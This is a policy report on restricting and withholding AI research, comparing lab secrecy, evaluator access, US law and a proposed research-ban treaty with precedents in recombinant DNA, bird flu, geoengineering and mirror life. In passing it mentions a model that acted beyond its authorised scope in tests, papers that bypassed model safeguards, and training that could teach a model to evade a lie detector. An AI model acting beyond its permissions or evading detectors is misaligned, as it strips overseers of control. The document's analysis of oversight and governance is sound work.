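By 2026 the leading labs were withholding whole models as well as papers. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partner companies, after its staff found that the model could discover and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, notes that Anthropic could have had other reasons. The model was expensive to run, and the company was already struggling to meet demand. Limited access also made it harder for Chinese companies to copy the model by training their own on its answers (distillation).

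Google placed similar restrictions on its Gemini 4 Argon model, offering it first only to selected cybersecurity workers, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (October 2026). OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference. In tests, the model had carried on with tasks outside its authorised scope without the user's permission.

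The table compares possible reasons for these decisions and for two other kinds of secrecy.

| What the lab withholds | Possible safety reason | Possible commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from everyone except selected partners | Attackers could use it to break into computers | It uses scarce computing power, and competitors could copy it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public | It acted without permission in tests | Little, since OpenAI gave up a product |
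| DeepMind's strategic papers, for six months | None reported | Competitors could use the results |
| Parts of outside evaluators' reports | A report might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed | It might reveal trade secrets |

A lab can withhold work for both safety and commercial reasons, so its motives are hard to judge from outside. Its choices about what to withhold, from whom and for how long are better evidence. A lab worried about misuse should give the material to people who can defend against the danger, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and lift the restriction when the danger has passed. A fixed six-month embargo fits a commercial motive better, because competitors gain less from a paper as time passes, while a dangerous recipe may be just as dangerous six months later.

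*On closed-door AI safety research* lists reasons why labs may keep the results of safety research private, including the danger of misuse, the effort of writing a paper, and the risk that published tests end up in the training data of future models. Current and former employees have also mentioned worries about publicity. The post describes this evidence as limited and anecdotal.

Stanford University (2025) reported that companies averaged 40 out of 100 on that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a significant fall from the year before. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models were also the least transparent, with little information about how companies had trained them, according to News' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026). The public might therefore never find out if a lab used the internals of one of these models to train it.

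There are exceptions. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He used them to argue that all labs should accept common limits, and that exceeding those limits should depend on how well the labs understand their models' behaviour. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a hostile summary of reporting by Axios, describes a dispute inside OpenAI and Anthropic about whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the breach of Hugging Face in July supports that objection.

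### Who can publish bad news about a lab?

Outside evaluators could correct a lab's tendency to hide its faults, but they usually need the lab's permission to see anything important. In October 2026, РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Russian-language summary of a Reuters report, described a dispute over who controls what evaluators publish. Anthropic said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by its new evaluators, though they choose their own methods and draw their own conclusions. OpenAI said it doesn't insist on fully editing the text but usually removes confidential information.

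OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face breach before it was final, and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions remained, but readers can't see the original, so they can't check how much the changes in emphasis mattered. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies.

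The evaluator METR negotiated better terms for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report. This lets a company protect real secrets while the evaluator controls the argument. A company could still weaken the report by blocking disclosure of the most damaging evidence, so the evaluator should at least be free to say that it has left evidence out.

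A lab could also hand publication decisions to an ethics board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that the board could write the lab's policy on dangerous information, review individual papers, or commission outside reviews. They note that the AI company Conjecture has published its policy, and they expect most AI companies have one but keep it private.

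How much a board can do depends on whether its decisions bind the company. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them. Google closed an advisory council a week after announcing it because of objections to some of the members. But an internal review committee at DeepMind played a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

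### What researchers do when nobody stops them

Academic authors usually decide for themselves what to withhold. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for breaking into computers. They found 35 by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, and the other 19 by following citations of two early papers. Those 19 were preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review.

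Happe scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it mentioned possible misuse and whether it advised defenders, and discussed difficult cases with Cito. They then had two language models score the same papers, and they reviewed every disagreement themselves.

| What the paper reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Protection for the researchers' own test environment | 91% |
| Possible misuse of the agent | 57% |
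| At least one concrete countermeasure against misuse | 15% |
| Advice to defenders specific to AI attackers | 7% |
| Only general security advice to defenders | 24% |
| Public release of the agent's source code | 39% |
| Refusal to release the code, or restricted access, for security reasons | 7% |

Only 8 of the 54 papers reported a concrete countermeasure, such as specific advice to defenders, restricted access to the code, or a private warning to a company about a flaw. In 9 papers, the researchers bypassed a language model's safeguards, but none reported telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito conclude that the precautions in these papers mostly protect the experiment, not the public.

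The study measures what authors wrote, and some may have taken precautions they didn't mention. In 43% of the papers, authors didn't state whether the code was available, so some may have withheld it for safety without explaining why. Many of the agents used well-known attacks, which ordinary security measures already help against. Only one paper reported a previously unknown flaw, so most authors had no new flaw to disclose.

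Of the papers that released code or attack prompts, 70% discussed misuse, compared with 44% of the rest. Authors who consider the danger may still release their work, and others may keep theirs private for unrelated reasons, such as untidy code.

Conferences are now asking authors to address ethics in more detail. The 2026 rules of USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, are the strictest of the six that Happe and Cito compare. Authors must include a separate ethics section, identify who could gain or be hurt, weigh the benefits against the harms, and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also describe how they reduced the risks or list the ones that remain. All six can reject a paper that breaks their ethics rules, but two explain those rules in only one or two sentences.

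NeurIPS asks for less than this, and its ethics reviewers can only advise. In 2020, it required a statement on wider impact for the first time and rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about harm without preventing any. They would rather have conferences ask explicitly how authors release their code and how they help defenders. Even a strict conference has little power over a preprint, since the work is already public. A rule could still influence authors who want a conference to accept the paper later.

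*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. About 59% agreed that research institutions should review potentially harmful work before publishing it. While 84% said that researchers must always publish a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model.

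The survey is old, and only 17% of the people invited took part. But its results help explain why the field's norms offer little protection against the harm critics fear from training on internals. A frontier lab already has better models than the one in the paper, so it mainly needs the description of the method, which most respondents thought researchers must always share.

### What American law can stop

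The US government would find it very difficult to ban an ordinary AI paper. Courts call an order that stops publication in advance a prior restraint, and the First Amendment makes such orders exceptionally hard to justify. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

The closest case in science came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its staff had worked out the design themselves, and they thought secrecy was keeping the public from scrutinizing nuclear policy. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment somebody produces it, a doctrine known as "born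 secret". The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published its article that November.

Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb article as an example of the unilateralist's curse, though they think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake. The case also shows that a court order against one publisher achieves little when others have the same information. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

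A judge would have much less reason to block a paper on training against a probe. The harm would depend on a lab later deciding to use the method, so the government would struggle to show that the paper itself would cause grave and immediate damage. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment also covers source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts haven't settled whether it covers a model's weights, which people can't read the way they read source code.

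American export controls separately protect open science. They restrict the transfer of certain technologies to foreign countries, and sometimes to foreign nationals inside the United States, but they exclude technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely, and on which they have accepted no publication limits for commercial or national-security reasons. Both company and university research can qualify.

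This exclusion protects openness well, but it wasn't designed for structured access, which means sharing a result with only a few trusted people. Cautious researchers who agree to keep a result private may lose the exclusion, and if the technology is on the control list, they may then need a licence to share it with a foreign colleague. Posting the result for everyone could be legally simpler.

The government can still restrict access to a company's unpublished model. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls, according to Xataka. Later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve early access "customer by customer".

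Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called this a de facto licensing regime. He was glad the government was acting but noted that it had no defined standard for deciding when a model is safe to release. Without a written standard, companies can't prepare for the government's review, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying the rules fairly.

The Constitution also limits only the government, so a lab can make its employees sign confidentiality agreements, a funder can attach conditions to a grant, and a conference can refuse a paper. Private organisations therefore make most of the decisions to withhold AI research, and they seldom have to justify them in court.

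### Could a ban on research hold?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go much further, because it would ban some research even if nobody published it. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) lists 28 possible measures for checking that people obey such restrictions, but leaves open which research a treaty should ban.

To find secret projects, he favours whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. He suggests paying informants 10–30% of the penalties collected, as the US financial regulator does. For known AI companies, he prefers automated tools that check code and monitor how people use AI models, with a human inspector brought in only when the tools find something suspicious. He also proposes placing full-time inspectors inside companies, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978. Companies would have to submit some research for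 review before publication, which in the United States would raise the problem of prior restraint again.

Small experiments would be very hard to catch. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing capacity of fewer than eight advanced AI chips, or roughly 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

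Goodfire's work on hallucinations was probably within this range. A round of reinforcement learning on a model with 12 billion weights takes about 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token by the usual rule of thumb, so five billion tokens would take about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. That is a twentieth of the level at which monitoring would start under the draft treaty. A government that wanted to stop such experiments would have to rely on people reporting their colleagues or on researchers obeying the law.

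Most people might obey a ban. Scher informally estimates that one would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, even a cut to 10% would mean that better algorithms took about forty years, instead of four, to reduce the computation a model needs from 10<sup>24</sup> operations to 10<sup>22</sup>. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers would pursue the most promising ideas first. But a ban could slow a field considerably even if some people ignored it.

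Large-scale use would be easier to control than small experiments. Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a secret project would eventually need a big cluster to test its best ideas. If inspectors reviewed the code on every large cluster, they could stop the project from using a forbidden method there. This is close to the control McGrath wanted at the frontier training run, and it could work without banning the earlier experiments.

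Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and he expects it to get worse as AI systems take over more of the research. A secret project today needs skilled people, who might reveal it. If AI could do all the work, the project would need only chips and a capable model. Several of his other proposals need technology that doesn't exist yet, particularly ways of proving what a chip is being used for.

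Governments could also abuse the system. Scher warns that they could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research the treaty allows. Officials could easily misjudge training on internals, since they could classify it as a way of making models more capable, a way of making them safer, or a threat to the tests that inspectors rely on. Scher says that predicting the later effects of research is inherently difficult, and a ban would require officials to do so before anyone had run the experiment.

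## What happened when other sciences restricted research for fear of its use?

Biologists and climate scientists have had to decide whether to restrict experiments before anyone knew how dangerous the experiments were. Geneticists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s mostly feared what might escape from their own laboratories. Solar geoengineering research is the closest parallel to the Goodfire dispute, because its critics mostly fear how others will later use the results.

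### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned a recombinant DNA experiment that would put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz hadn't seriously considered this risk before, and she gave up the experiment.

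Other researchers were soon moving genes between species. In July 1974, Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria kinds of resistance genes they didn't already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says everyone observed the pause.

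The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and decided that research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work in the United States, issued its version of the rules in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical precaution, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on exit. Some experiments also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

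The NIH could amend the rules as evidence came in, and within a few years researchers had found that the dangers were minimal. The National Library of Medicine says the pause slowed progress only briefly. By 2004, according to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. The fear was therefore mostly wrong, but acting on it did little harm to research, and nobody could have known in 1974 how the experiments would turn out.

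At the start of the Asilomar conference, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants not to discuss military uses or the genetic engineering of people. Berg later defended this, saying that the organisers expected society to deal with such issues "as they became imminent and estimable". His reasoning is close to the argument for applying safeguards when AI is deployed.

Commercial use was closer than the agenda suggested. Yi reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Both named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, before the NIH issued its rules, which didn't bind privately funded work.

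In early 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco were racing to clone the insulin gene, and a researcher there used a plasmid that the NIH hadn't yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach in February but kept working with the resulting bacteria for a time before destroying them. Berg doubts that the Asilomar model would work as well for disputes in which people have strong economic interests.

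The rules have lasted much longer than the pause. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces the paperwork for low-risk research.

### Bird flu

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. They wanted to learn whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Critics feared that the new viruses might escape or that a terrorist might copy the method.

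In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The researchers had already made the viruses, so the restriction couldn't reduce the risk of an accident while making them. It also failed within months, partly because nobody had a workable system for giving the full papers to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions, approving Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers were published by June.

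Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. Anthony Fauci, who led the US institute that funded the research, believed its benefits outweighed the risks. He wrote in 2012 that scientists still had a responsibility to address public concerns, even if this delayed important experiments. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson (2026) objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the dispute began. He is a virologist who campaigns against such research, but his point about timing is fair, because an assessment is most useful before the virus exists.

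In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the United States paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review, and by 2019 officials had allowed Fouchier's and Kawaoka's research to resume. The pause delayed the disputed work for years but did not settle whether anyone should do it.

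President Trump ordered another halt in May 2025 and asked for a new policy within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed this deadline. The policy didn't appear until July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily or resists treatment. An independent board reviews proposals that might meet this definition. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

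The policy is fairly strict, but it doesn't ban privately funded work, which would require legislation. It also generally permits purely computational research, including software that designs new organisms, and applies once a proposal includes making a dangerous one. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government will monitor AI in biology but hasn't banned its use in hazardous projects.

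The downsides of these restrictions are still uncertain. Some projects had already been on hold for about a year when NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said they would stay paused until the agency had its own rules and the review board was in place. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the broad definition to make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the ban and reads it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. But officials may have some room to disagree with that reading, because a footnote directs them to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures.

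### Solar geoengineering

The disputed geoengineering experiments have been tiny compared with the use that critics fear. Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release up to about 2 kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon roughly 20 kilometres up, then fly back through the plume to see how the particles behaved. Cooling the planet could take a million tonnes of material a year, about 500 million times as much. Critics objected to where the research might lead, and few thought the experiment itself would damage the climate.

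The philosopher Dale Jamieson made an early version of this argument in *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996). He warned that a research programme often creates a community of researchers who promote the technology they study. Later critics added that research makes a technology cheaper and more familiar, and attracts investors who want it used. Politicians may also cut emissions less because they expect a backup, the effect Quaas and colleagues modelled.

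Defenders of the research reply that scientists study many technologies nobody ends up using, and that experiments might reveal a side effect serious enough to rule out geoengineering. They also argue that a government facing a climate emergency might try geoengineering even without the research, and would do less damage if it understood the side effects. A small experiment doesn't commit anyone to a large one, because governments can require separate approval for each increase in scale.

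Research is less likely to rule out a technology than it may seem, because researchers who find a flaw often look for a way round it. The Harvard team was interested in calcium carbonate partly because sulphates, the usual proposal, can damage the ozone layer. If calcium carbonate worked, the research would have made deployment less harmful and therefore more likely. That might be a good outcome, but it would worry anyone who thinks that no government or company should control the world's temperature, however safe the particles are.

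Frank Biermann and colleagues hold roughly this view. In *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement* (2022), they argue that the world has no fair way to govern the technology. They want governments to commit to five things:

- no public funding to develop it
- no outdoor experiments
- no patents
- no deployment, even if somebody else develops the technology
- no support for it as a policy option in international institutions

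Proponents of the proposed agreement say it wouldn't ban climate research as such. Hundreds of academics have signed a letter supporting it, but governments haven't adopted it.

SCoPEx ended without any such ban. In 2021 the team wanted to test its balloon and equipment in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected to the project and to the lack of consultation. An advisory committee that Harvard had set up recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had consulted the Swedish public. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024. The immediate loss was the measurements that could have tested computer models of how the particles behave.

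Less careful groups went ahead. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American startup, launched two balloons in Mexico, each containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide, and did not monitor what happened to the gas. The company later sold "cooling credits" to pay for more launches, and Mexico announced that it would ban such experiments. Make Sunsets had much less to lose than Harvard's project, which was open to pressure because it had an advisory committee, a public plan and a reputation to protect.

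A better-funded company, Stardust, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. It said it would deploy them only if governments asked it to, and it planned to begin tests in April 2026 inside a modified aircraft, without releasing particles into the air. Critics who warned of a slippery slope had predicted such investors. But Stardust raised its money after Harvard abandoned its experiment, so stopping one prominent university project wasn't enough to keep investors away.

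Public research has also resumed. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon would expose milligrams of mineral dust to conditions in the stratosphere and bring it back. In the United States, Tennessee and Florida have banned releasing substances into the air to change the weather or the amount of sunlight. These bans restrict outdoor tests and deployment but not computer modelling.

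So far, decades of research haven't led any government to try to cool the planet this way. This is some evidence that research doesn't easily lead to use, though the research has been small in scale and the worst warming is still to come.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses mostly left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes the resulting fear that such bacteria could cause disease in people, animals and plants.

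In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and called for a stop to work aimed at creating mirror bacteria. Some of them had spent years working towards that goal. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that somebody could build such an organism within 10 to 30 years. Their call came at a much earlier stage of research than the restrictions on recombinant DNA or bird flu, before anyone could do the dangerous experiment.

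In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some signatories of the warning say that free research has produced many unforeseen breakthroughs, but that research on mirror bacteria should be an exception. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a reason to think the exception could last. Mirror bacteria don't exist and seem to have few substantial benefits, so they should be easier to give up than nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm.

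Some of the steps towards mirror bacteria are more useful. Mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, according to BBC Science Focus, so they might make good drugs. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) also lists long-term information storage as a hoped-for application. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning didn't want to stop research on mirror molecules for such purposes.

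But a mirror ribosome, the machinery that builds proteins, could help manufacture those drugs and would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes meetings that year in Manchester and at the US National Academies about where the research should stop. Scientists would lose useful drugs if they stopped too early, but if they waited too long, only the final assembly of a mirror cell would remain to be done.

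Some scientists also questioned how large the danger was. An immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) thought the technical report behind the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and which existing drugs might help.

Institutions have differed in how strictly they treat research on mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder simply added mirror biology to its guidance on research with a risk of misuse. Participants at a 2025 conference held in the spirit of Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The US policy of July 2026 went further in practice by classing the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function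 research, which makes it ineligible for federal money.

Researchers have given up little so far by holding back, and their restraint hasn't been seriously tested, because nobody can yet build the organism. However, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to do so was growing. The restraint would be seriously tested when a laboratory was one step from building the organism and had a reason to go ahead.

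### What carries over to AI

The table compares the four cases with training on internals.

| Case | What people restricted | How long it held | Commercial demand | Can people recognise the harmful step in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months, followed by safety rules | Weak in 1974, strong by 1976 | Partly, from the genes and the host |
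| H5N1 | Publication, then US funding | Months for the papers, just over three years for the first funding pause, and a new halt since 2025 | Weak | Partly, since experts must predict what a change will do |
| Solar geoengineering | SCoPEx, through public pressure | Permanently for SCoPEx, but not for the field | Small but growing | Yes, because it requires releasing huge amounts of material |
| Mirror life | Work towards a whole mirror bacterium | Since December 2024 | Weak for bacteria, stronger for mirror drugs | Yes for the organism, less clearly for its parts |
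| Training on internals | Nothing by law, though critics discourage it | Not applicable | Potentially strong | Rarely, without testing the trained model |

The 1974 pause held because only a fairly small group of specialists could do the work, most of them knew one another, and in the United States they mostly depended on one funder. None of these conditions holds for small AI experiments, since anyone who can rent a few chips can run one.

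Frontier training is closer to the genetics of 1974 in one respect, because only a handful of companies can afford it. But they pay for it themselves, so no public funder can stop them by withholding money. Restricting frontier runs would require a law or an agreement among the companies, and any agreement would have to withstand pressure like that which the insulin race put on the NIH rules. A frontier lab in 2026 has far more money at stake than Genentech did when Boyer founded it. If training on internals makes a model cheat less at paid work, customers and safety researchers will both want it for that reason.

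Research is much easier to restrict when people can describe the forbidden object, as they can with mirror life. A funder can refuse to pay for a living mirror cell without knowing exactly how somebody would build it. Training on internals, by contrast, is a method that can make a model's code tidier, reduce its hallucinations or teach it to evade a lie detector. Developers often can't tell which of these they have done until they check the trained model with other tools. Banning the whole method would therefore stop harmless uses too, and banning only the harmful uses would require running the experiments that identify them.

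The gain-of-function policy deals with a similar uncertainty by requiring researchers to stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours if their work might meet the definition of dangerous research. A frontier lab could likewise stop a training run and report it when detectors kept out of training began to fail. This would work only if the lab checked those detectors regularly and reported to someone outside the lab.

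Biologists also have reason to restrict small experiments, because the organisms can escape and spread. Small AI models mostly don't pose this danger. One infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic, and an escaped mirror bacterium could keep multiplying without anyone choosing to use it. The NIH rules of 1976 reduced the danger by requiring researchers to use bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. A small model with no access to outside systems is already more like those weakened bacteria, because it can't spread by itself.
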